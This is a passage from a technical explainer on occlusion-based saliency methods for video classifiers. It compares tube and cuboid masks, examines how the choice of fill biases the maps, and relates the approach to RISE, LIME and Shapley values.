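One forward and one backward pass supply all the derivatives, and each mask then requires only a sum. Random fills no longer need extra passes either, because the formula is linear in v and averaging over many fills gives the same result as using the average fill once. The approximated version uses this property to sample its fill from nearby patches.

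But the approximation turns AOSA into a gradient method. Each colour value contributes a fixed amount, its derivative times its difference from the fill, and the mask only determines which amounts are added. With a fill of zero, this is the gradient times the input, summed over each tube. The user needs access to the network's gradient, so the method no longer works on a black box.

The approximation also leaves out interactions between regions, because it can only add up their separate effects. For the toy violin classifier, the estimated drop is correct when one cue is hidden, but when both are hidden it is twice the whole score. The approximation therefore can't show what happens when related parts are hidden together, which was the purpose of merging tubes.

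The Taylor expansion also assumes that the colour values change by only a small amount. Uchiyama and colleagues justify this by saying that the hidden region is typically small, but the values within a small region can still change a lot. A tube of 16 by 16 pixels through 16 frames is only 2 percent of the clip, but it contains 12,288 colour values, and any of them may go from white to black.

Saturation can make the linear estimate far too small. Suppose hiding the diver lowers the log-odds of "Diving" from 10 to −2. The probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of the probability at the starting point is p(1−p) = 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the drop is 12 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005. The same slope multiplies the estimate for every region, so the ranking of the regions may still be right even though the sizes are wrong. Using the logit as the class score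 would avoid this error, but not errors from the many nonlinear layers before it.

The conference paper acknowledges that the error may be large when the estimated drop is large. It picks out masks with unusually high or low estimates and recomputes those estimates with a gradient taken at a clip that already has a region hidden. The extended paper describes a different step, which sets a pixel's contribution to zero if replacing the pixel would raise the score. This makes the maps cleaner, but the sum of the contributions no longer estimates the score drop. For example, if half of a tube contributes 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the estimated drop is 0, but the modified sum is 0.5.

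### How well the tube masks did

Uchiyama and colleagues ran their main tests on three datasets. On UCF101, they used all 3,783 test videos and the 50-layer versions of R3D and R(2+1)D, pretrained on Kinetics-700 and then fine-tuned. They also used ten validation videos per class from Kinetics-700, with the same two networks, and from Kinetics-400, with SlowFast and TimeSformer. The comparison included the cuboid mask, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the input. It also included STEP, Li and colleagues' method, which searches for the best mask by optimisation. The table gives the overall scores, where higher is better.

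| Dataset and network | Cuboid | Tube | Tube, approximated | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, R3D | 0.424 | 0.489 | 0.428 | 0.426 | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| UCF101, R(2+1)D | 0.419 | 0.507 | 0.460 | 0.429 | 0.219 | 0.457 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 0.261 | 0.282 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.123 | 0.217 |
| Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | 0.301 | 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.235 | 0.092 | 0.259 |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
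| Kinetics-400, TimeSformer | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.018 |

The tube beat the cuboid in every row and every other method in the first four. On TimeSformer, SmoothGrad was slightly ahead. (The deletion and insertion scores behind the two STEP entries for Kinetics-400 are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.)

The size of the tube's advantage is less certain. On UCF101 with R3D, the cuboid and the tube had almost the same deletion AUC, 0.160 and 0.158, and nearly all of the gain came from insertion. The conference paper reports the same comparison on the same test set, but there the cuboid was slightly better on deletion, at 0.149 against 0.155. Its overall scores work out to 0.482 for the cuboid and 0.516 for the tube, a gap of 0.034 instead of 0.065. Since the same group's results differ by about a factor of two, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in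 the table shouldn't carry much weight.

The comparison also changed several things at once. On UCF101, the cuboid lasted 8 frames and the tube 16, so a single tube hid twice as many pixels, and a merged one could hide up to eight times as many. The gain may come partly from hiding things for longer. The published comparison doesn't include a fixed mask of 16 by 16 pixels through all 16 frames, which would separate the effect of duration from that of following the motion and need only 169 passes. On Kinetics-700, the tubes were only 8 pixels wide, so a single tube hid half as many pixels as the cuboid. Single tubes still came out ahead by 0.020 on R3D and 0.010 on R(2+1)D, so hiding more pixels doesn't explain the whole gain, but the remaining effect is small.

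The pointing game showed a larger difference. On the part of UCF101 that has boxes around the acting people, the hit rate with R3D was 52.2 percent for the cuboid and 68.2 percent for the tube. The corresponding figures in the conference paper are 65.9 and 73.3 percent. Part of the gain follows from the method itself, because the test checks each frame separately. A tube that covers a person in the first frame usually covers the same person in the others, so one correct identification can produce 16 hits, while a cuboid stays in place and can miss the person once they move.

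The approximated version scored even higher, with 76.3 percent on R3D, which seems odd for an estimate of the exact method's result. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that this is because derivatives emphasise edges, and the boxes around people contain many edges. But their ablation suggests that the gain came from two additions to the approximation, the sampled fill and the step that removes negative contributions. Without them, the approximation scored only 48.9 percent, worse than even the cuboid. The exact method used neither addition, so the comparison doesn't show what it would have scored with a better fill.

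They also randomized the weights of R3D layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps lost their structure, as expected if they depend on what the network has learned.

The average time per map on R3D varied by a factor of almost 900:

| Method | Seconds per map |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 |
| Tube, approximated (196 masks) | 0.30 |
| Tube (196 masks) | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.26 |
| Tube (784 masks) | 2.55 |
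| Cuboid | 4.76 |
| STEP | 18.71 |

The tube scan was 6.5 times as fast as the cuboid scan, mainly because it used fewer masks. The cuboid scan needed 4.3 times as many passes, with 845 masks against 196. A coarser step would have cut its time too. The approximation replaces the 196 passes with one forward and one backward pass but saves only a little more than half the time. Grad-CAM needs a similar number of passes and takes 0.02 seconds, so most of the approximation's remaining 0.3 seconds presumably goes into optical flow, masks and fill values.

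### Cuts, moving cameras and late arrivals

In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) prefer cuboids to regions that follow optical flow because, they argue, cuboids cope better with cuts, camera movement, and objects that enter or leave the picture. A region that follows the flow also spans the whole clip, so every frame gets the same relevance.

Optical flow is meaningless across a cut, because the change between the two frames doesn't come from movement. A tube that follows a swimmer may therefore continue on the scoreboard in the next shot. How often this happens depends on which frames the network takes as input. Sixteen consecutive frames last about half a second and rarely contain a cut. Frames spread over several seconds contain one more often, and they also show larger movements, which are harder for optical flow to follow. A program could look for abrupt changes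 between frames and place a new grid of anchor points after each one.

Camera movement is a weaker objection to tubes that follow the optical flow. When the camera pans, everything in the picture shifts, so a fixed cuboid hides something different in every frame. The flow includes this shift, so a tube can stay on the same object. At the edges, however, old tubes leave the picture and no tube covers the content that enters.

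The same applies to people who enter late. In one example from *REVEX*, a person who is absent from the first frame appears at the left towards the end of the video, and a single large region stretches to cover both the person and the surroundings. This happens because the method places all its anchor points in the first frame, which optical flow does not require. A method could instead start from the middle frame and follow the flow in both directions, or add an anchor point wherever a gap opens, though each new tube requires one more pass through the classifier.

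The objection about time is correct for AOSA as published. The network runs once for each tube, so a diver gets the same score on the board as in the air, and the maps change over time mainly because the tubes move. Uchiyama and colleagues say that their maps vary smoothly, whereas those from Grad-CAM and the cuboid cannot show changes over time. But an 8-frame cuboid gets separate scores for the beginning and the end of the clip. A tube could do this too if it were shorter. Hiding each of the 196 tubes separately in frames 1 to 8, 5 to 12 and 9 to 16 would take 588 passes, not many more than the 507 for the cuboid.

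Gaya-Morey and colleagues also compared the two masks on TimeSformer and two convolutional networks, TANet and TPN. They used 30 videos from each of Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D, a collection of everyday activities filmed at home with fixed cameras. Their cuboid scan used about 1,000 passes per video. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Cuboid | Tube, merged | Tube, single |
|---|---|---|---|
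| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 35.0% | 26.1% | 30.5% |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 40.0% | 26.7% | 28.9% |
| Average overlap with the box (higher is better) | 12.3% | 15.4% | 13.8% |

Average drop is the loss of confidence when the regions the map ranks highly stay in the clip and the others are usually removed. The overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the area they cover together.

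The cuboid did better on deletion and the pointing game, while merged tubes did better on the other three measures, though only narrowly on insertion. The overall score was 0.26 for the cuboid and 0.22 for the merged tube, the reverse of the ranking that Uchiyama and colleagues found. The pointing game used only 30 videos, all from UCF101, on each of three networks. Its percentages therefore represent 36 hits out of 90 for the cuboid and 24 for the merged tube, and a few videos could change that result. On deletion, the tube was slightly better on TANet but clearly worse on TPN and TimeSformer.

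Videos in Kinetics-400 often contain cuts and camera movement, while those in ETRI-Activity3D contain neither. Measured by average drop, the cuboid did well on Kinetics-400 and much worse on the other two datasets. This is consistent with the argument that fixed masks are most useful where tracking fails, as at cuts, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that simply extending the patch through time is enough to produce accurate explanations. Their results support the weaker claim that following the object doesn't reliably improve the map, at least with tubes that all start in the first frame.

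### Better trackers

Optical flow was the practical choice in 2022, but newer programs can follow whole objects. SAM 2 is a segmentation model, meaning it traces the outlines of objects. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model follows its outline through the video. The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) also describes SAM 2's successor, SAM 3, which accepts a short phrase or an example image and combines detection with tracking. Given the phrase "person", such a model could detect someone who enters halfway through the clip, whom a grid on the first frame would miss.

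Trackers have also improved on difficult footage. *SAMITE* (2025) builds on SAM 2 and reports results for 14 kinds of difficulty in LaSOT, a collection of videos for testing trackers. Its tracking score was at least 3 percentage points above that of the next best tracker tested under camera movement, rotation, partial or full occlusion, and some other conditions. *SAMITE* does not list objects leaving the picture completely among the cases where it was especially strong, so this part of the objection may still hold.

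An outline would fix several weaknesses of merged tubes. It covers a whole person without including another runner across the track, and it doesn't use the direction of motion to decide which parts belong together. Hiding one object at a time would also take few passes, perhaps ten for a clip with ten objects.

Outlining objects requires someone to choose which objects to look for. If the network recognises diving by the ripples in the pool, a user who asks only for people will never test the ripples. A grid of anchor points is cruder but covers the whole first frame. It would be safer to use outlines for the objects and a grid for everything else.

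Tracked regions are already used to explain networks that classify point-cloud videos, in which each frame is a set of points in three-dimensional space. One comparison method in *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) deletes each tracked region in turn, which is the same idea as a tube mask. However, results on point clouds are only indirect evidence about a 3D CNN that works on ordinary video.

To supply the missing information about time, *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) instead optimises two masks together, one for areas of the picture and one for frames. The first blurs areas that don't matter, and the second replaces inactive frames with the nearest active one. The method can therefore mark a frame as unimportant even if the object in it matters elsewhere in the clip, which a tube through every frame cannot do.

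Better tracking could worsen one problem, which is that a moving mask can itself reveal the object's motion. A grey box that follows a diver from the board to the water hides the body but, unlike a fixed box, traces the path of the dive. A close-fitting mask also preserves the diver's shape. If the network relies on motion, the score may therefore stay high even though the diver is hidden.

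## What should replace the hidden pixels?

A mask's contents affect the score, as do its shape and movement. A convolutional network can't skip pixels, so hiding a region means replacing its pixel values with others. The score drop therefore reflects both the loss of evidence in the region and the network's response to the replacement values.

### A black patch on an empty wall

Suppose a network gives "Diving" a probability of 0.88, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. A black patch then covers a piece of blank wall that contributes nothing to the score, but the patch itself adds a dark rectangle. The log-odds may rise to 3 if the network associates dark rectangles with springboards, or fall to 1 if it associates them with pianos. Covering the diver would combine this effect with the loss of the diver, which alone would lower the log-odds by 1.5.

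| Effect of the patch itself on the log-odds | Score drop over the wall | Score drop over the diver |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.072 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.258 |
| −1 | 0.150 | 0.503 |

The diver is worth the same to the network in every row, but the measured drop varies by a factor of eight.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, report a case involving an overhead image of farmland. When a black rectangle hid part of the fields, the probability of "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The farmland still in view could explain why the probability didn't fall, but not why it rose. Unless the hidden fields looked unlike farmland, the rectangle itself must have raised the probability.

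The general problem is distribution shift, the difference between the changed inputs and the network's training data. Training on ordinary pictures does little to constrain the network's output for a picture with a black rectangle in it.

### Flat colours

A flat fill removes everything inside the patch and reveals only the patch's outline. Black is a common choice. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used it for all six methods in their first comparison on video, although they note that a constant colour may not occur in the training data. Black adds strong edges on a bright background and hardly any on a dark one. It also can't test anything that is already black. If a violinist wears a black suit, covering the suit changes nothing in the input, so the score doesn't drop however much the network relies on the suit.

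Whether black is a suitable fill depends on what it means in the images. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a convolutional network that marks flooded areas in radar images, where water looks dark. When they filled patches with the lowest value in the image, the maps rated land as more important than water, because a dark patch on land resembled water and disrupted the network's prediction. But when they removed regions in the order of these maps, the prediction held up until they reached the water, which showed that the fill had exaggerated the importance of land. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), by contrast, the images are maps of silicon wafers in which zero stands for the background, so filling with zeros is a natural way to remove evidence.

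Grey and the average colour of the dataset are closer to most content than black is, so patches filled with them usually have weaker edges, though the edges are just as straight. Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, chose the dataset average when they hid whole frames from video detectors, one of them built on 3D convolutions, because it reduces the distribution shift with almost no overhead. "Zero fill" can mean either black or the average colour, because many programs subtract the dataset average from a clip before passing it to the network. Multiplying by the mask before this subtraction produces black, and multiplying after it produces the average colour.

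By default, version 0.7.0 of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, replaces hidden pixels with the average of the picture. It computes one number over all pixels and channels, so for a colour picture the average is a brightness rather than a colour. It also fills only one channel at a time, which makes no difference for a single-channel scan but leaves the object visible in the other two channels of a colour clip. The default patch is 15 pixels wide in every direction and moves in steps of 1. A colour clip of 16×112×112 would need 602,112 runs, and most patches would cover more than half of the frames. Anyone who applies such a tool to video should set these values by hand.

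The usual image version of LIME, a method that hides many regions at once, fills each hidden region with that region's own average colour. This creates only weak edges, but the network can still use the colour. A swimming pool, for example, becomes a flat blue area, which may be enough for the network to classify the video.

### Blur, noise and borrowed pixels

Blurring removes texture and fine detail and adds few hard edges, but it leaves colour and coarse shape visible. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. A small drop in the classifier's score under blur may therefore mean only that the classifier doesn't need the fine detail. In a clip, a blurred diver also keeps moving, so most of the evidence from motion remains.

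Random noise removes the content but fills the patch with very fine edges. When Schlegel and Hänsch added noise to parts of their radar images, the network consistently classified those parts as water. On video, the user must also decide whether to use the same noise in every frame or generate new noise for each frame, which makes the patch flicker.

A less disruptive option is to draw each hidden pixel from the brightness values that occur in the picture. *IBO* (2024), which deals with tissue images, describes this as more realistic than blackening or blurring, though it can still leave artefacts. This method keeps the picture's mix of light and dark but destroys the arrangement. Shuffling the pixels inside the patch instead keeps the patch's own mix. A patch of even water then hardly changes, but a patch across a shoreline becomes jumbled. The shuffled maps in the radar study therefore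 highlighted shorelines and gave little indication of whether the water or the land mattered.

The fill can also be based on the pixels around the patch. Schlegel and Hänsch drew a single value from a distribution fitted to those pixels, which keeps the patch's edges weak where the surroundings are even. However, the patch then extends its surroundings, so hiding a swimmer's arm also adds a little more pool to the picture. Patches copied from other pictures have realistic texture but a seam around them, and they may introduce evidence for another class.

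### Averaging over possible contents

Any single fill is one arbitrary guess at what could have been there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, averaged over many guesses instead. Their method, prediction difference analysis, asks what the network would predict if the contents of a patch were unknown. Let x_w be the contents of the patch, x_rest the rest of the picture and c the class. Then

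p(c | x_rest) = Σ p(x_w | x_rest) · p(c | x_rest, x_w), summed over all possible contents x_w

Every possible content counts in proportion to how likely it is, given the rest of the picture. The importance of the patch is the loss in log-odds, which they call the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x_rest), where odds = p/(1 − p)

For example, if the probability is 0.9 for the original picture and averages 0.6 over the possible contents, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5. The weight of evidence is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

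Computing the full sum is infeasible for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, so Zintgraf and colleagues took ten samples per patch. Marginal sampling uses patches from the same position in other photographs, regardless of the surrounding pixels. Conditional sampling draws the patch's contents from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on the pixels immediately around it. This assumes that pixels depend mainly on their close neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the picture. In the published examples, conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated on the object.

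The drawback is the amount of computation. A patch of this size has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions in a 224-pixel image, so ten samples at each position require 462,250 runs. Each image took between 20 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

Conditional sampling also changes what the map means. A region now scores highly only if it matters to the class and can't be predicted from its neighbours. In a photograph, this mostly lowers the scores of regions like the middle of a clear sky. In a clip, it could lower almost every region's score, because a patch's contents can be predicted very well from the frames before and after it. A sampler that used those frames would put the diver back, so the class score would not drop.

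Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content based on what it learned from many images, raises the same difficulty. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that used inpainting to remove tumours or replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue, and argues that the results stay within the classifier's training distribution. A good inpainting removes the object and leaves hardly any false edges. But if a violinist's arms are still in view, the model may well paint another violin between them, or it could paint something that supports a different class. The score drop then depends on what the inpainting model paints, and the user has to check the filled frames to see what the classifier received.

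### How much the fill changes the map

Jain and colleagues tested how the fill itself affects predictions, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares and blacked them out step by step for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With half the squares black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. They call this effect of the fill missingness bias. Filling with the dataset average or random colours instead of black made little difference. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

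A vision transformer (ViT), like TimeSformer, works on a set of patches. Self-attention accepts a set of any size, so a ViT can leave out the hidden patches. In a comparison with ResNet-50, a ViT that did this mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. The ViT was also much more stable than ResNet-50 when both received black squares, so the ability to omit patches accounts for only part of its advantage.

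The bias also affected the maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the most important squares for every pair of colours. The squares agreed barely more than random selections would.

This result applies less directly to occlusion sensitivity, which hides one patch at a time and so never shows the network a crossword-like pattern. The radar study is closer, because its patches were single squares in a sliding scan, but its maps still contradicted one another when the fill changed. With the lowest value as the fill, nearly every region appeared to support the prediction. With the average value of land, water supported the prediction in some groups of scenes and counted against it in others. Three of the five fills gave similar maps: the average of land, values from nearby, and patches from other images. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute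 this to the data, which are mostly land, so a random draw usually produces land too. Agreement between maps is therefore weak evidence if the fills resemble one another.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found smaller effects for a related method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference image to the real one. It tested twelve reference images. For one network, the deletion scores were about 0.537 with zeros, ones, a random colour or the channel average, and slightly worse with blur, at 0.564. The effects differed between networks and followed no general pattern. However, two quite different maps can have the same deletion score, and a gradient method does not put a hard-edged patch into the picture. In the wafer study, which used methods native to each kind of network, changing the fill in the deletion test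 from zeros to blur moved one small transformer's score from a middling 0.440 to 0.700, the worst result of all.

Black patches can also mislead transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a ViT correctly detected a tumour. When black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when the masking avoided the central area, where tumours were most likely to be. This may be because black is normal in a brain scan, so a black patch looks like a healthy region, whereas a black square in a photograph doesn't look like anything in particular.

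They measure the bias by comparing how often the network chooses each class. If p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that it assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs, then

bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

If an even split between "tumour" and "healthy" becomes 10 to 90 under masking, the bias is 0.37. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the bias can be zero even when the predictions are unstable.

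All these studies use still images. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, one of which concluded that the choice must suit the task and the field. For video, the safest approach is to repeat the scan with two or three dissimilar fills, such as the dataset average, blur and inpainting, and to trust the regions that stand out under all of them.

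### Training the network on masked inputs

If black squares confuse a network because it has never seen them, it can be trained on images that contain them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the squares blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. Before retraining, its LIME maps were no better than random ones at finding squares whose removal changed the prediction, but afterward they were better. Retraining made little difference to the ViT that leaves patches out.

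The objection to retraining the network on masked inputs is that the map then explains a different network. Jain and colleagues credit this objection to the inventors of a test that judges maps by retraining, who raised it against their own method. The retrained network may rely on different cues, and those cues are what the map is meant to reveal. With half of every picture missing, a network does better in training if it learns several cues for each class. It might then recognise diving from either the pool or the diver, where the original used only the pool. The objection doesn't apply if people will use the retrained network itself, but it is decisive if the aim is to explain an existing network. A user with only black-box access can't retrain the network anyway.

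Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. Their method multiplies the vector of logits z by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

R(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the original network's predicted class for the unmasked input. On medical data, this reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did, while replacing black with the average pixel value gave inconsistent results. For m classes, the correction has m² + m parameters to fit, which is 6 for two classes but 160,400 for Kinetics-400. They therefore suggest a simpler form of W when there are many classes.

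This fitting goal is awkward for an explanation because the correction is fitted to recover the original class whatever the mask hides, even the tumour. If a correction met the goal perfectly, masking would never change the predicted class, leaving nothing to map. A linear correction is too simple to do this, but it may remove some of the real effect along with the bias. It also raised the accuracy on complete inputs, so the corrected classifier must disagree with the original on some of them.

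### Subtracting the effect of an equal area

Another remedy leaves both the network and the fill alone and measures the reaction to the fill separately. Hide a region of the same size and shape somewhere else in the clip, with the same fill, and subtract its score drop. If R is the region of interest and C is the control region, the result is

[f(x) − f(x with R hidden)] − [f(x) − f(x with C hidden)] = f(x with C hidden) − f(x with R hidden)

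The original score cancels, leaving a comparison between two clips that both contain a patch. Any effect of the patch's mere presence therefore applies to both.

In the example of the diver and the wall, this control recovers the diver's true value exactly if the drops are measured in log-odds. The log-odds are 3, 2 or 1 with the wall hidden, depending on the row, and 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5 with the diver hidden, so the difference is always the true value of 1.5. The control helps less with probabilities, because saturation still distorts the drops after the subtraction, and they range from 0.14 to 0.35.

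A suitable control region is hard to find. It should contain no evidence for the class, but the purpose of the map is to locate that evidence. If the control covers part of the pool, the subtraction removes a real effect. The effect of a patch also depends on its surroundings. A black patch stands out on a white wall but is invisible on a dark curtain, and in the radar images a dark patch imitated water only when it lay on land.

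A better test therefore uses many control regions with similar brightness and a similar distance from the edge of the picture. Suppose hiding the diver lowers the score by 0.5. If hiding each of twenty controls lowers it by 0.05 to 0.15, the diver clearly matters, but if the range is 0.1 to 0.6, the measurement doesn't separate the effect of hiding the diver from the effect of the fill. Jain and colleagues ran a rough version of this comparison when they blacked out the least salient squares first. Their result suggests that controls for a convolutional network can have large effects when the mask covers much of the picture. Researchers have applied an equal-area control to heart-ultrasound videos.

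### What a patch adds to a moving picture

In a clip, the fill also creates false evidence about motion. The edges of a fixed patch stand still while the content around them moves, so when the camera pans, the patch looks like an object travelling with the camera. A network trained on YouTube videos may have already processed still edges in channel logos and captions, but a large rectangle in the middle of the action is less common in such videos.

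A patch that covers only some of the frames adds a sudden change when it appears and again when it disappears. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 over three successive frames outputs zero on water with a constant brightness of 0.6. When a black patch appears, the output jumps to −0.6 at every pixel of the patch, and when the patch disappears, it jumps to +0.6. A 16-by-16-pixel patch changes 256 pixels at once, whereas a diver of the same size moving at 6 pixels per frame uncovers only a narrow strip of water in each frame. To a network that relies on motion, the patch may therefore stand out more than anything else in the clip.

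These jumps can distort how important the map makes different frames look. Suppose an 8-frame cuboid scans a 16-frame clip at frames 1 to 8, 5 to 12 and 9 to 16. At the first position the patch disappears partway through the clip, at the last it appears partway through, and at the middle it does both. If each jump lowers the score a little, the middle of the clip will look more important than its ends, even if all the frames matter equally.

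Fading the patch in and out over a few frames would soften the jumps, much as RISE's soft-edged masks avoid sharp borders in space. However, the object would remain partly visible during the fade. Filling the patch with the same region of the frame just before the patch appears avoids the first jump but leaves a motionless copy of the object in view. Replacing a whole frame with a copy involves the same trade-off.

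Masks that change from frame to frame can be very disruptive. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) blacked out all but 24 of the 128 vertical strips in each frame. The visible strips changed from frame to frame, so every part of the scene appeared within a short time. People could still recognise the action almost as well as before, but the models' accuracy fell to between 0 and 12 percent across the variants tested. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of hiding one small patch from a classifier, because the models tested answer questions about videos and the masks covered 81 percent of each frame.

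For a video, an equal-area control should also appear and disappear in the same frames as the patch it is compared with. If that patch is a tube mask, the control should follow the same path from a different starting point.

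## Is it better to hide several regions at once?

Occlusion sensitivity hides only one region at a time, so its map was blank for the toy goldfinch classifier. Several methods therefore hide many regions in the same run, chosen at random or by searching for the combination that matters most.

### Three choices behind every method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, occlusion sensitivity among them, follow the same plan. Each method makes three choices:

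1. How to remove part of the input, for example by filling it with zeros or blurring it.
2. Which output to watch, such as the score for one class or the size of the classifier's error.
3. How to summarise the results, since a clip with d regions has 2^d combinations of visible and hidden regions.

Let D be the set of all regions, S the set left visible, and u(S) the class score when only S is visible. The score drop for region i is then u(D) − u(D without i).

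The table places occlusion sensitivity among its relatives. All of them watch the class score or a simple function of it.

| Method | How it removes a region | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | Zeros | Score drop from hiding the region alone |
| Prediction difference analysis | Average over likely contents | Score drop from hiding the region alone |
| RISE | Zeros | Average score while the region is visible |
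| LIME, for images | Chosen default values | Coefficients of a linear fit |
| SHAP | Average over possible contents | Shapley value |
| Extremal perturbation | Blur | Small set of regions that keeps the score high |

Any fill can be used with any summary. Hiding more regions at once does not solve the problem of what to put in their place.

Realistic removal can work badly with hiding one region at a time. To explain a network that recognises handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues trained a second network, a surrogate, to reproduce the first one's output when part of the picture was missing. Hiding one pixel at a time then had a negligible effect and left a noisy map, probably because the neighbouring pixels still carried the information. In video, the neighbouring frames carry it too, so more realistic removal strengthens the case for hiding several regions together.

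### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE keeps or hides every region at random, usually with equal probability, and records the class score. It repeats this with many masks. The value of a region is the average score over the masks that keep it:

A(i) = Σ_k m_k(i) · f(m_k·x + (1−m_k)·v) / Σ_k m_k(i)

Here m_k is the k-th mask and v is the fill, which is black in the original method. RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly, so the hidden areas have soft edges. Where m_k(i) lies between 0 and 1, the mask counts in proportion to that value.

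Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE for images and named video as future work. Gaya-Morey and colleagues extended it to video by adding a time dimension to the grid. They used 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 cells and 1,000 masks per clip, whereas the original image experiments used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the network.

Unlike a score drop, a RISE value is not a difference, so a region that has no effect gets the average score over all the masks, which can be far above zero. The colours in a RISE map are therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the same map. Covert and colleagues point out that subtracting the average score over the masks that hide the region would give the Banzhaf value, a game-theory measure of voting power, which is zero for a region that has no effect.

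### LIME: fitting a linear model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides a random selection of regions in each run, but it summarises the runs by fitting a linear model. Each region gets a coefficient b_i, and the model predicts the class score by adding up the coefficients of the visible regions. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ_S π(S) · (b_0 + Σ_{i in S} b_i − u(S))² + Ω(b)

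The constant b_0 is the predicted score when everything is hidden. The weight π(S) determines how much each combination counts, and Ω is an optional penalty that can push small coefficients to zero.

Without the penalty, the weights determine what the coefficients mean. Covert and colleagues proved that if only the complete input and the inputs with one region hidden have nonzero weight, the fit returns exactly the score drops of occlusion sensitivity. If all combinations have equal weight, it returns the Banzhaf values. The methods therefore differ mostly in which combinations they examine.

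A linear model can fit badly. For the goldfinch classifier, with equal weights, the best fit is b_0 = 0.225 and 0.45 for each cue. It predicts a score of 1.125 with both cues visible, where the true score is 0.9, and 0.225 with both hidden, where the true score is 0. An error this large shows that the effects of the cues do not simply add up. Anyone who publishes a LIME map could report the error next to it without running the classifier again.

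### The Shapley value: sharing out the score

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. In an explanation, the regions are the members and the class score is the winnings. Start with everything hidden, reveal the regions one by one in random order, and note how much the score rises when region i appears. The average rise over all possible orders is the region's Shapley value:

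φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|), summed over all sets S of the other regions

C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S, so each size counts equally. The values add up to the difference between the score of the complete clip and the score with everything hidden. A region that never changes the score gets zero, and two regions that always have the same effect get the same value. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries for reasons like these.

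A video has too many combinations of regions to compute the Shapley value exactly. A grid of 196 cells has about 10^59 combinations, whereas occlusion sensitivity needs only 196 runs. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, samples combinations and fits LIME's linear model to them with weights that yield the Shapley value. The weights are largest for combinations with very few or very many visible regions. With 200 regions, all the combinations with one visible region together carry about 50 times as much weight as all those with 100.

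### Two redundant cues, and ten

The three toy classifiers show the advantage of these summaries. The table gives each cue's occlusion, RISE and Shapley values, and the RISE value of a piece of background that has no effect. RISE keeps each region with probability one half.

| Classifier | Occlusion, each cue | RISE, each cue | RISE, background | Shapley, each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch: either cue is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
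| Violin: both cues are necessary | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.405 |
| Average of the cues | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For the goldfinch classifier, the score is 0.9 whenever cue A is visible, so RISE gives A the value 0.9. The background gets 0.675, because one mask in four hides both cues. The Shapley value gives A 0.45, because revealing A raises the score by 0.9 if A is revealed before B and by nothing if it is revealed after. Both methods give the two cues equal credit, whereas single occlusion gives them none.

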